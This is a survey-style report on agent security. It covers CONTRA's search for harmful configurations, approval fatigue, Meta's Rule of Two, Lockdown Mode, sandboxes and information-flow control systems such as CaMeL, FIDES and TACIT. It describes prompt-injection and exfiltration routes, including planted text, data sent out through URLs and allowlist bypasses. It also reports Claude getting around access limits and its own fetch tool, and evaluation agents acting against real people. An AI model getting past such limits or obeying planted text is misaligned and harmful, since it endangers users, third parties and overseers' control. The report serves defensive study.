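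CONTRA is an automated search for file changes that lead an agent to carry out a harmful action. The researchers took the 473 most downloaded skills on ClawHub and had a language model propose harmful actions for each, such as deleting large numbers of messages. Removing the minor ones left 1,590 target actions. For each target, the search starts from a fresh OpenClaw installation and uses a model to write five variants, each with one file changed. It runs the agents with simulated tools, and a judge model rates how close each came to the target. The search then picks an earlier variant, favouring the promising ones, and changes it again. It stops when an agent carries out the harmful action or after 25 rounds. The model that writes the variants may not request the action directly or use tricks such as hidden instructions.

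The search succeeded for 39.2% of the target actions, and at least once for 75.1% of the skills. Changing a single file was enough for only 8.3% of the targets. The success rate rose most when the search changed two or three files, and changing more added little. No success required changing more than five files.

In one case the search gave an agent with access to Slack, a workplace chat service, a "Digital Hygiene" principle and a regular clean-up job. The principle treated deleting messages as one of the agent's core skills and discouraged it from asking first. The job then gave it a recurring reason to delete messages with nobody watching. Reviewing each file alone could miss their combined effect, just as reviewing each tool alone misses a joint rule in Spera's framework. The 8.3% may understate what one change can do, because the search builds on earlier variants and many of the configurations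 it tries can therefore contain several changes.

A separate language model rated 91.8% of the successful configurations benign, meaning only that it found no direct instructions to take the harmful action and no manipulative tricks. It rated none of the successful configurations for the most severe class of action, which included the Slack deletions, as malicious. A careful deployer might still object to a file that tells an agent to delete things without asking.

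The 39.2% is also not the chance that an ordinary user's agent will misbehave, because the search had a harmful goal and could try up to 125 configurations to reach it, whereas a user writes one and has no such goal. Nöther and colleagues go too far in concluding that a misconfigured agent is a greater risk than an agent under attack. They base this partly on a smaller comparison in which planted text achieved only 7.8% of the targets, but they describe no similar search for better planted text. They also tested only open-weight models, none of them among today's strongest, and success rates ranged from 32.5% to 75.3% on a subset of skills.

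The most useful finding for a deployer may be about scheduled jobs. Of the successful configurations, 68.7% changed the Heartbeat file. Agents running a scheduled job were generally reluctant to ask the user for confirmation, so they acted alone. A host could require approval for deletions and outgoing messages during scheduled jobs, whatever the personal files contain.

A separate model, not the agent under test, made CONTRA's changes. An agent that maintains its own memory and instructions could drift into a similar configuration, but the study does not measure how often that happens.

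### How carefully people approve requests

Approval prompts are supposed to catch what the other settings miss. But people pay less attention as prompts pile up, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. By August 2026, users were approving 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic had reported earlier.

Anthropic tested how often people catch a dangerous command, using 1,053 paid professional testers who knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through a coding session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in the session, and about 5% refused when it appeared after 50 or more other prompts.

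The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, where mistakes had no consequences for them, so people may be more careful with their own files. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was introducing an automatic replacement for the prompts. But the artificial setting alone can't easily explain the fall from 17% to 5%, because it was the same throughout.

The replacement, called auto mode, uses a classifier (a model that sorts actions into safe and risky) to review each tool call. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. Requiring human approval as well would have blocked only six more. Auto mode is much better than a tired reviewer, but Anthropic states that it does not eliminate risk. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

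People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Part of the gap may exist because people have preferences about plans but not about routine commands. An approved plan limits the agent only if the host blocks actions outside it.

Careful review does not help when the reviewer cannot see what the agent sees. Eykholt and colleagues tested a bug-fixing agent that a project owner started by tagging a bug report. The agent's developers treated the tag as consent to "any and all actions performed by the agent". However, an attacker could add instructions to the report that the agent would read but the web page would not display, so an owner could read every visible word and approve the work without knowing about them.

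### Models that work around restrictions

A model can also get past a limit without changing any setting or asking anyone. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Claude reached data that a site had restricted to people who had an access token or had paid a fee. It also used outside services to get around limits in its own web-fetching tool. In other cases it submitted a sensitive form that it should not have, or exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact and notified the agencies.

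The fetching tool is the clearest example of an agent being able to do more than it was permitted to do. Claude could get around the tool's limits through a service elsewhere on the web without editing them, so protecting the settings file would have made no difference.

Anthropic responded by switching off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). The Ukrainian news report *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026) adds that access will stay off until the company is confident it can control its agents. Anthropic also acknowledged that its alignment training, which is meant to make models behave as intended, was not yet sufficient for web search and computer use.

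Cutting the internet connection removes every workaround that needs the live web, including those nobody has thought of, provided the connection is really cut. In the more serious incidents in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the evaluators had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected, and Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. A deployer should therefore test the block by trying to connect from inside the agent's environment.

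## Restrictions that work by removing something the harm needs

The reasoning behind cutting an agent's internet connection applies to any harm that requires something specific. If neither the agent's configuration nor anything the agent can reach supplies that requirement, the harm cannot happen, whatever the model outputs. The deployer therefore does not have to predict how an attacker will word a message or how a model will misread a request.

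### When removing one ingredient is enough

Spera's closure calculation makes the argument exact. Suppose every rule that produces a leak requires the ability to send, the agent starts without that ability, and no rule can produce it. The ability is then missing in every round of the calculation, so no leak rule can fire. This holds even if the deployer's list of rules is incomplete, as long as no missing rule supplies the ability to send or produces a leak without it.

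A removal prevents the harm only if it blocks every route to it. The office assistant has two minimal unsafe sets, one with the shell and one without. Both include reading untrusted content, so removing that ability alone prevents the leak. Removing only the message tool does not, because the shell can also send data out. If the shell can also download untrusted pages, the deployer also has to remove or confine the shell to cut off untrusted content.

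Detecting attacks is a less dependable defence. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares recognising a well-made attack to recognising a lie, often without the necessary context. One attack from 2025, an email that read like ordinary office correspondence about a restructuring, worked half the time in testing with one particular user request. Willison's *Prompt injection* discusses *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper in which 14 researchers tried to get past twelve published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the success rates originally reported for most of them were near zero.

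### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea of a missing ingredient into design advice. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta advises giving an agent at most two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state (for example, by overwriting a file or making a payment) or communicate externally.

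If a task needs all three within one session, the agent should not work on its own, and Meta requires at least human approval or another reliable check. Because the rule includes changes of state, it applies to more than the lethal trifecta, which covers only data theft.

Meta illustrates the rule with a hypothetical email assistant and three other agents.

| Property removed | Email assistant | Another agent |
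|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | Reads mail only from trusted senders | A coding agent on company systems reads only data that passes a filter on who wrote it |
| Sensitive access | Works in a test environment | A web research agent uses a browser with no saved logins |
| Outside effects | Writes only to trusted recipients, or after a person checks the draft | A travel assistant asks before booking and opens only addresses from trusted sources |

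Only some of these measures reduce the severity of risks "deterministically", which is how Meta describes the effect of following the rule. If the host enforces a list of recipients, planted text cannot get the email assistant to write to anyone else. Checking drafts, however, depends on a person's attention. Restricting mail to trusted senders may also let untrusted text through, because a friend can forward a stranger's message. To prevent that, the host would have to check who wrote the text as well as who sent it.

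Meta lists several limits of its rule. An agent that follows it can still make mistakes, hold more privileges than it needs, or give a wrong answer after reading planted text. A user can confirm a warning without reading it. The rule also suits some useful agents poorly, such as those that work in the background, where stopping for approval would be disruptive. Meta is researching whether an oversight agent could do the approving, but the restriction would then depend on a model's judgement again. Counting properties one session at a time also misses text carried over in memory, as with the office assistant's Monday notes.

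### Which systems count as sensitive

Meta's original diagram marked every pair of properties as safe. Willison liked the rule but objected to calling one pair safe, because an agent that reads untrusted text and can change state may do harm even without access to private data or systems. He added that an exception for this pair would undermine the rule's simplicity.

Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the second property covers access to any sensitive system, private or not. An agent without that property can freely write to and communicate with other systems, except those that matter to its user's security. It might run in a tight sandbox, for instance. Meta also changed the label on the pairs from "safe" to "lower risk".

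The reply answers the objection but makes it harder for a deployer to decide which properties an agent has. Suppose the office assistant reads the web and can edit the company's public website, but has no access to private data. A deployer might count two properties, but on Ayzenberg's reading the website is a sensitive system, so there are three. Before applying the rule, the deployer has to work out which systems an agent could do damage through, and that is a large part of any security review.

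Ayzenberg's definition also leaves out harm to other people. Meta's web research agent may fill in forms and send requests to any address, which could harm whoever runs those sites. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a serious case of such harm when it gave agents internet access during a hacking evaluation, to match the tools a real attacker would have. In a few runs, the agents took sustained action against real people that went beyond their task. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its highest-risk hacking tests. It resumed most of its evaluations only after tightening internet access, adding real-time monitoring and reassessing how it designs the tests.

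### ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode is an optional ChatGPT setting that closes many of the routes by which data can leave. OpenAI released it for organisations in February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts in June. The current help page, OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, lists these restrictions:

- Web browsing uses only cached (stored) copies of pages, so results may be out of date or missing.
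- ChatGPT may not display images in ordinary answers or retrieve them from the web, though users can still upload and generate images.
- Deep research, which compiles long reports from the web, is off, and so is agent mode.
- Users cannot let code from Canvas, ChatGPT's workspace for writing and code, access the network.
- ChatGPT cannot download files for analysis, but it can still work on files the user uploads.
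- On personal accounts, connected apps lose live access and the ability to make changes where these conflict with the mode's protections.

Browsing is restricted because loading a page also sends data out. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a website receives the full address of each request and commonly logs it. If planted text gets the model to request an address that contains private data, whoever runs the site can read that data in the log. The user may see nothing, because the request can happen in the background while an image loads.

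According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), cached browsing lets the model read a stored copy of a page, and no live request leaves OpenAI's network. The model might still compose the address an attacker wanted, but the attacker's server would never receive it.

Outside Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT has a milder protection that keeps most of the live web available. A separate crawler, which has no access to anyone's conversations, builds an index of public web addresses. ChatGPT automatically loads an address only if it is in the index, because an address that was already public is much less likely to contain the user's private data. If the address is not in the index, OpenAI tells the agent to try another site or shows the user a warning. The user can still open the link, so the protection depends partly on how carefully people read warnings.

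#### What Lockdown Mode leaves open

Planted text can still reach the model through a cached page or an uploaded file and make its answer wrong. For example, a user who asks whether a supplier is reliable might get a false answer even if no data leaves ChatGPT.

Lockdown Mode does not change how memory works, and personal users can turn it off for a single chat, so planted text that a locked chat saves to memory could influence a later chat with live web access. The mode also does not affect network access in Codex, which has its own settings. A programmer who uses both products on the same confidential files would have to restrict Codex separately.

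In company-managed workspaces, Lockdown Mode does not automatically turn off all apps, and administrators choose which ones stay available. OpenAI advises against enabling untrusted apps, and against letting a trusted app make changes that an outsider might be able to see. Reading from a trusted app is a medium risk, because it changes nothing but can bring in private data that an attacker wants. An administrator who lets an app post publicly restores a way to send data out, which the mode is meant to remove.

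OpenAI warns that there may still be a risk of data leaving through enabled apps, new techniques and "unforeseen combinations of capabilities". On a personal account, the restriction on browsing comes close to a firm limit on data leaving by that route. In a managed workspace, how well data is protected depends on what every enabled app can do.

#### Why OpenAI does not recommend it to everyone

In February, OpenAI described the mode as "not necessary for most users". It is meant for a small group, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, who face more advanced threats and can accept fewer features. OpenAI has other defences for everyone else, and reports that safety training led the model to refuse in most of the attacks the company knows of.

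Willison (2026) welcomes Lockdown Mode because it does not rely on another AI system that an attacker might also fool. But Willison also argues that its existence implies ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a determined attacker. This inference is fair and consistent with OpenAI's advice. The default settings make theft unlikely, which may be enough for someone whose chats contain little a stranger would want, but a lawyer with confidential case files has more reason to accept Lockdown Mode's restrictions.

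### Sandboxes and allowed destinations

Coding agents rely heavily on the shell, so their deployers usually confine it instead of removing it. In Claude Code, the operating system enforces the sandbox on each shell command and any program the command starts. The limits hold whatever command the model writes, even if a permitted program does more than its name suggests. Sandboxed commands can't reach the network directly. Their requests go through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each destination against an allowlist, which is empty until the user adds to it.

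Claude Code's sandbox is off by default and covers only shell commands. Claude Code's own file and web tools run outside it, as do local MCP servers. Sandboxed commands can write only to a few folders, but by default they can read almost the whole computer, including files that contain passwords. If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code by default runs commands without it. A deployer can apply one limit to everything by running all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine.

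The file limits and network limits also depend on each other. Anthropic warns that an agent without network limits could send out sensitive files, while one without file limits could alter the system to gain network access. A deployer who relaxes one should therefore check that the agent cannot use the change to get around the other.

An allowlist keeps data from an attacker only if the attacker cannot receive it through an allowed destination. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can let data out. The attacker may be one of the millions of people who can publish there. Docker's *Policies* likewise warns users of its agent sandboxes that allowing such a domain permits access to everything on it, including other users' content. Docker's "Balanced" policy nevertheless allows code hosts, while "Locked Down" requires the user to allow every destination explicitly. Willison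 describes a coding tool whose default allowlist included a site where anyone can collect and read incoming requests.

Redirects can also get around a list. Many legitimate sites forward visitors elsewhere, so a program that checks only the first address may approve a request that ends at an attacker's server. Claude Code's proxy allows or blocks a request based on the site name that a command supplies, and by default it does not inspect encrypted traffic, so a program can sometimes disguise where its traffic is going. Some allowed services also fetch other pages on request, like the outside services that Claude used to get around the limits of its own web-fetching tool.

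For each destination, the deployer needs to find out who can read what the agent sends and whether the service passes it on. A company server that only staff can read may be acceptable, but a public code host is acceptable only if something also controls which accounts the agent can write to. Anthropic's fix for Cowork did this by accepting only requests with the session's own token.

### Sandboxes and stronger models

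A sandbox has to withstand the particular model inside it. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both models, with their cyber safeguards off, broke into AISI's hardest simulated company network without human help in every completed run, while an older model never succeeded. Because the test used a network, it does not show that either model could escape a given sandbox, but it is a good reason not to assume that a flaw is harmless because finding it would take an expert. So a deployer should retest a sandbox after changing the model.

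Leaving out something the harm requires stays effective longer than putting it behind a barrier. For example, a more capable model may get past a filter that protects a password, but it cannot take a password from a machine that has never stored one.

Credential masking in Claude Code limits an agent's access to an account's token while still letting it use the account. Sandboxed commands receive a placeholder instead of the access token, and a proxy substitutes the real token when a request goes to a host the user has allowed. The agent can still misuse the account through permitted requests, but the command has no real token to copy into a report or send to a stranger. The real token is still on the user's machine outside the sandbox, so an agent that escaped might find it.

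### Settings that leave some risks unchanged

Tightening a setting does little against an attack that does not depend on that setting. Puppala, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Fence*, offer some evidence of this from eight agent designs, including AutoGPT and LangGraph. Each design ran on the same model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, with the same 91 research questions. The researchers introduced 14 kinds of attack over several turns, through channels such as retrieved documents, tool results and memory. They used the logs to identify security breaks, such as an agent using a tool without authorisation or adopting an attacker's goal.

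Under standard settings, the average break rate ranged from 0.29 for LangGraph to 0.51 for AutoGPT. The researchers then loosened one setting at a time, for instance by widening tool access, allowing more retries or weakening the sandbox.

| Attack | Standard settings | Looser settings | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusing delegation between agents | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| Abusing code execution | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.27 |
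| Running up the user's costs | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.23 |
| Poisoning the documents an agent retrieves | 0.47 | Not given | Under 0.10 |
| Manipulating the agent's plan | 0.44 | Not given | Under 0.10 |

The paper's text calls the rise of 0.23 the largest, but the rises for delegation and code execution are larger.

A weaker sandbox gives an attacker more to do with an agent that runs code, but it matters less to an attacker who wants the agent to believe a planted document, because the agent reads the document either way. Restricting persistent memory, which the document attack does use, had more effect. When the researchers stopped two of the agents from writing to persistent memory, breaks from poisoned documents and manipulated plans fell by up to 35%. Most of the breaks remained, probably because a planted document can also mislead an agent within the same session.

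Puppala and colleagues call risks that respond to budgets, retries and tool access "knob-fixable", which is too optimistic for code execution. The code-execution attack still succeeded 22% of the time under standard settings, so those settings had not removed anything it needed.

The exact rates are also doubtful. For attacks that confuse an agent about who has authority, the paper reports an average break rate of 0.54. But by its own labels, seven of the eight designs had rates below 0.30, so the average would be at most about 0.39 even if the eighth design failed every time. The model is also well behind today's leading ones. The finding that settings affect some attacks much more than others is easier to believe than any of the exact figures.

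### What an agent loses

Users who turn on Lockdown Mode lose many of the features that let ChatGPT work on the web. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* calls the trade-off significant. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's security chief, acknowledges that ChatGPT becomes less useful but considers the trade-off worthwhile for people at elevated risk.

How much usefulness an agent loses depends on which ingredient the deployer removes. Willison argues that outgoing routes are by far the easiest to restrict without making a system much less useful. To check the delivery date, the office assistant has to read the supplier's website, which is untrusted input, and the contract, which is private data. It doesn't need to message anyone outside the company, because it only has to tell a colleague. But each request to the live web can also carry data out, and the assistant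 needs the live web because a cached page may not show the current delivery date.

Changing the agent's access partway through the task would solve most of this problem. Meta accepts that an agent can safely switch from one pair of properties to another within a session if it can't switch back. The office assistant could fetch the supplier's page before it has seen anything private. The host would then cut off web access for the rest of the session, give the assistant the contract, and let it message only the one colleague.

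Planted text on the supplier's page could still put a wrong date in that message, but it could not get the contract to a stranger. The restriction works only if the host loads no private notes from memory before the web request and does not restore web access later, even if the assistant asks to check the date again.

Restrictions also lose their effect when people make exceptions to get their work done. Docker's commands and most database programs do not work inside Claude Code's sandbox. A user can exclude a command from the sandbox, but it then runs with all of the user's access. If that command runs a script that Claude can edit, Claude can use it to run other code outside the sandbox. When a program needs only an extra folder or address, Anthropic suggests allowing just that, so the command stays in the sandbox. OpenAI is similarly concerned that strict lists of trusted sites can produce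 so many false alarms that people learn to click through the warnings.

When a job requires everything the harm needs, the deployer may still be able to cap the damage. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds and will sometimes believe a customer's false story. A separate system limits how much the worker can refund to each customer. With a limit of $50, an agent that believes every story refunds at most $50 per customer. Someone with a hundred accounts could still take $5,000, so the deployer would also need a limit on the total.

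## Formal guarantees from tracking data and typed permissions

A cap works for refunds because a company can tolerate small losses, but a single message can leak a whole contract. If a job needs private data, untrusted text and a way to send messages, the deployer can keep all three and restrict where particular data may go. The office assistant keeps its web, file and messaging tools, and the host blocks only messages that would send the contract to someone not permitted to read it. In Spera's framework, this removes the rule that produces a leak rather than one of the rule's inputs. Researchers have proved that some such limits hold whatever the model writes, but each proof has conditions that the deployer must check.

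### Labelling the office assistant's data

Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data and blocks actions that would send the data where its label forbids. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), each label has an integrity part, which marks the data as trusted or untrusted depending on whether an attacker could have written it, and a confidentiality part, which lists the people who may read it.

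When data are combined, the result is labeled untrusted if any source is untrusted, and only people who may read every source may read it. A model's output can depend on anything in its context, so the host gives the output the combined label of everything in that context.

Suppose the assistant reads the supplier's web page and then the contract, which the user, the colleague and the company's lawyer are allowed to read. It then checks a stock list, which the user, the colleague and the warehouse are allowed to read.

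| Latest item in the context | Integrity of the context | Who may read the output |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | Trusted | Anyone |
| Supplier's page | Untrusted | Anyone |
| Contract | Untrusted | User, colleague, lawyer |
| Stock list | Untrusted | User, colleague |

Before each tool call, the host checks the label against a policy. One of the two basic policies Costa and colleagues describe, a confidentiality policy, allows a message only if every recipient may read everything that went into it. Under this policy, the assistant could now write to the colleague but not to the lawyer, the warehouse or the supplier. Planted text could still influence the assistant's actions, but it could not make the assistant send the contract to an outsider in a message.

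An integrity policy is much stricter because it allows a consequential action only if nothing untrusted influenced it. It would block even the message to the colleague, because text on the supplier's page might have prompted it.

Labels also cover conclusions the model draws itself. A guard that looks for copied text would miss the expense report that hinted at a job search, but a label on the report would combine the labels of the bank statement, calendar and other sources. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives another example with no attacker. Alex asks an agent to answer his email. Priya has sent him a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who is not yet allowed to see the figures, has asked about them. The permitted readers of a reply based on both emails are {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent cannot send it to Marco on its own. If Priya had copied Marco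 on her email, the agent could send him the reply.

### CaMeL

The integrity policy would stop the office assistant from finishing its job. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, avoids this by settling what the agent will do before it reads anything untrusted. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, describes the process:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
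2. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. If the program needs something from untrusted text, a second model with no tools extracts it. The planning model never sees that text.
4. The interpreter stores each extracted value with a record of where it came from and who may read it, and checks these records against a policy at each tool call.

The office assistant's program would fetch the supplier's page, have the second model extract the delivery date, and send the colleague both that date and the one from the contract. Planted text could change the extracted date, but it could not add a recipient or another tool call.

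*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) quotes CaMeL's original results on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants instructions in simulated office, banking, travel and Slack tasks. With OpenAI's o4-mini-high, one of 963 attacks succeeded, and CaMeL's task completion rate ranged from 62.5% in banking to 81.4% in office work. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, no attack succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 1.4% of the travel tasks and about half the tasks in each of the other three settings.

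Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, reran CaMeL with and without its policy checks on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each, to measure what the checks contribute. With GPT-5.2 and no attacks, CaMeL completed 32 of 48 runs with the checks off and 18 with them on. Across two models, counting only the runs that finished, 5 of 622 attacks succeeded with the checks off and none of 588 with them on. The fixed plan therefore left few attacks for the checks to stop, and the checks reduced the number of completed runs by almost half.

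Two of those five attacks show how a fixed plan can fail. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it precisely, so the planning model wrote a program that could carry out whichever tool call the file specified. The program did not change after the agent read the file, but whoever wrote the file chose which actions the agent took.

Ordinary plans can also contain branches. If the office assistant's program sends a message only when the two dates differ, planted text can determine whether the message goes out. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this branch steering. It also notes that policies are hard to apply to agents that operate a screen, because the effect of a click depends on what is under the pointer. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to agents that call other agents. Its guarantee has the same gap, since untrusted data can determine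 which branches of the overall plan run but can't add new ones.

### FIDES

In Costa and colleagues' own system, FIDES, the model chooses each tool call after seeing earlier results, as in an ordinary agent, so it does not need a complete plan in advance. If a result would make the context's label stricter, the host stores the result in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to a tool without reading its contents, or have a separate model with no tools answer a question about them. That answer goes into another variable. The main model can also read a variable's contents, but the context then takes on the variable's label.

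Storing the supplier's page in a variable keeps the office assistant's context trusted. The host can require that the decision to send a message and the choice of recipient come from a trusted context, while allowing an untrusted date in the message.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo in 2025. The table shows the share of tasks that GPT-4o agents completed without attacks.

| Setting | No defence | Policy checks alone | FIDES with checks |
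|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

The researchers counted 152 successful attacks against the undefended agent and none against FIDES. AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded three successes against FIDES, which the researchers attribute to scoring errors and to actions that their policies allow.

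The loss of usefulness, described as "modest", averages 34 percentage points with GPT-4o. Some of that loss occurred because the model confused variables or made unnecessary calls. The o1 reasoning model handled variables better and raised FIDES's travel score from 41% to 68%. Today's models would probably do even better, but no model can complete a task that the policy forbids.

The FIDES proof establishes explicit secrecy, which means that private data cannot flow directly into anything public. It does not cover what an outsider might learn from the choice and order of the agent's tool calls. Costa and colleagues considered full noninterference too restrictive, because in practice it would forbid any publicly visible tool call after the agent has read something private.

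### The LLMbda calculus

CaMeL came without a comparable proof, and Garby and colleagues found two leaks in its tracking. One occurs when the program skips a step. Suppose a program sets a note to "low" and changes it to "high" only if the contract price is above some threshold. CaMeL makes the note's label stricter only if the change happens. Otherwise the note stays labeled public, even though "low" reveals that the price is not above the threshold.

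The other leak occurs because CaMeL retries failed programs. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret. The retry loop is ordinary Python outside the tracked interpreter, so an attacker who can make it repeat could extract a whole secret bit by bit.

To rule out such mistakes, Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a minimal programming language in which every value has a label. Programs in it can query a model, run code that the model writes, and copy or clear a conversation. The central theorem is a form of noninterference. If two runs differ only in data that an observer may not see, the observer cannot tell them apart by their results, except through whether they finish. In symbols, for every observer level m:

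If C₀ ∼ₘ C₁ and e₀ ∼ₘ e₁, then ⟦pc ⊢ C₀, e₀⟧ₘ ⌣ ⟦pc ⊢ C₁, e₁⟧ₘ.

- C₀ and C₁ are the conversations at the start, and e₀ and e₁ are the programs with their data.
- ∼ₘ means that the two sides differ only in parts whose labels hide them from the observer.
- pc is the label of whatever influenced the decision to run the program, and is the same on both sides.
- ⟦…⟧ₘ gives the probability of each final result that the observer can distinguish. The probabilities add up to less than 1 if some runs never finish or fail a label check.
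- μ ⌣ ν means that some set of probabilities ω, adding up to at most 1, is at least as large as both μ and ν for every result.

Suppose the observer is the supplier and the two runs differ only in the highest price the contract allows. If both programs always finish, μ and ν each add up to 1, so ω cannot exceed either. Then μ and ν are equal, and the supplier learns nothing about that price from the result. If 10% of runs fail to finish with one price and 20% with the other, the distance between μ and ν (half the sum of their absolute differences) is at most the average of the two failure rates, 0.15.

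The proof constructs ω from a version of the program that skips every step whose label hides it from the observer. Skipping these steps makes the two runs identical and never makes any visible result less likely. The proof covers every program in the language, including agents that write and run their own code. Garby and colleagues checked it in the proof assistant Lean.

The theorem assumes that incoming data have the right labels and that the model's replies depend only on the conversation the program sends. A provider that carried information from one conversation to another would violate the second assumption. Tools and data sources must be part of the program, which Garby and colleagues list as a limitation because real services are not. A program can retry inside the language without losing its labels, but the proof does not cover a person or scheduler who keeps restarting blocked runs,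 much like CaMeL's retry loop.

RANDORI, an agent written in LLMbda, completed 36 of 48 banking runs using GPT-5.2 with its checks on, twice as many as CaMeL did with checks on. RANDORI had an advantage in this comparison because it enforces only some of CaMeL's policies and lets its planning model mark chosen data as trusted. Its completion rate also has a wide 95% confidence interval, 75% plus or minus 19 points, because the runs covered only 16 different tasks.

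Across three models, attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs. But in 97 of the 144 pairings of a task with an attack, the attack needed a tool call or file read that the user's task would never include. Fixing the plan in advance generally defeats those attacks without any labels, which makes the result less impressive.

### Typed permissions in Scala

Odersky and colleagues' system, TACIT, checks the agent's code before it runs. The agent writes short programs in Scala 3 instead of calling tools directly. Files, network connections and other resources are capabilities in Hardy's sense, so a program can use only the ones it holds. Scala's compiler records in each function's type which capabilities it can use.

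A wrapper called Classified holds the contents of a confidential file. The program can process the contents only by passing the wrapper a pure function, which uses no capabilities and so cannot write a file or contact another computer. A function that counts the words in the contents has the type String -> Int, and the compiler accepts it. If the function also wrote to another file, f, its type would be String ->{f} Int, and the compiler would reject the program before any of it ran. Results stay in the wrapper. When the program prints a result, the user sees its contents, but the agent sees only "Classified(****)".

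The cloud model can therefore write the code without access to the contract. To get a summary, the program passes the wrapped text to a separate trusted model, which returns a summary that is also wrapped. The office assistant could send the colleague information about the contract only if the deployer supplied a tool that accepts wrapped data and sends it to permitted people.

The compiler also forbids language features that could hide a capability, such as unchecked type conversions. Access to a folder lasts only for one block of code, and the compiler rejects any attempt to keep it for later.

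Odersky and colleagues tested two models on a software project that contained secret files. In 120 runs, they paired ordinary tasks with planted instructions. In another 11 runs, the user asked for the secrets directly or under a pretext.

| Model | Leaks, wrapped | Leaks, unwrapped | Tasks completed, wrapped | Tasks completed, unwrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 of 131 | 2 of 131 | 99.2% | 83.3% |
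| MiniMax M2.5 | 0 of 131 | 11 of 131 | 90.0% | 88.3% |

Sonnet's lower completion rate without the wrapper may be an artefact, since it often ran out of time or stopped to warn the user. The zeros mainly show that the software works as designed. They matter more because the compiler can rule out these leaks for every program.

On AgentDojo, one of 1,926 attacks succeeded. In that case, the agent booked the right hotel but quoted a review in which the attacker had recommended another, which the benchmark counted as a successful attack. With o4-mini-high, TACIT completed 52.9% of office tasks and CaMeL completed 81.4%, a larger gap than Odersky and colleagues suggest when they call the two systems' completion rates comparable.

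Having to write Scala for TACIT did not seem to be an obstacle for the models. On simulated customer service tasks, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher with TACIT than with ordinary tool calls. On a set of software repair tasks, MiniMax M2.5 scored 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% without it.

### Checking before or during execution

A compiler examines every path through a program, including branches that a particular run would skip, so it can catch leaks like CaMeL's unchanged note. It also rejects a program before any of it runs. A run-time check can stop a job after the office assistant has sent one message but not the second, and restarting may send the first message twice. RANDORI rehearses each program on simulated data to reduce this problem, but rehearsal does not reveal label errors, so the real run can still stop partway.

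Run-time checks can use facts that are not in the code. For example, Microsoft's prototype looks up a chat channel's current members to determine whether a message may be sent there. TACIT also leaves some checks until run time, such as whether a file path is inside the permitted folder.

Odersky and colleagues argue that run-time tracking loses its labels once a value enters the model's conversation. FIDES and LLMbda avoid this by labelling the conversation itself, but that restricts everything the agent does afterwards. *CaMeLoT* combines the two approaches by adding checks in temporal logic, a notation for the order of events, so that a system like CaMeL can verify a plan before running it.

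### When labels spread too far

One untrusted page restricts everything the office assistant writes afterwards, even a message unrelated to the page, as in the tainted sessions that Das and colleagues tested. This is why checks alone reduced the Slack score in the FIDES tests from 93.3% to 20.0%. Garby and colleagues report a similar drop for TypeGuard, a Haskell system, which completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks without its policies and 8 with them.

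Most systems respond by keeping restricted data out of the main context. FIDES uses variables, CaMeL uses its second model, and TACIT wraps individual values. LLMbda programs can query a model in a temporary copy of the conversation and then discard the copy. Costa and colleagues also cite work that identifies which messages influenced an answer and regenerates it from those alone, so that the answer can have a less restrictive label.

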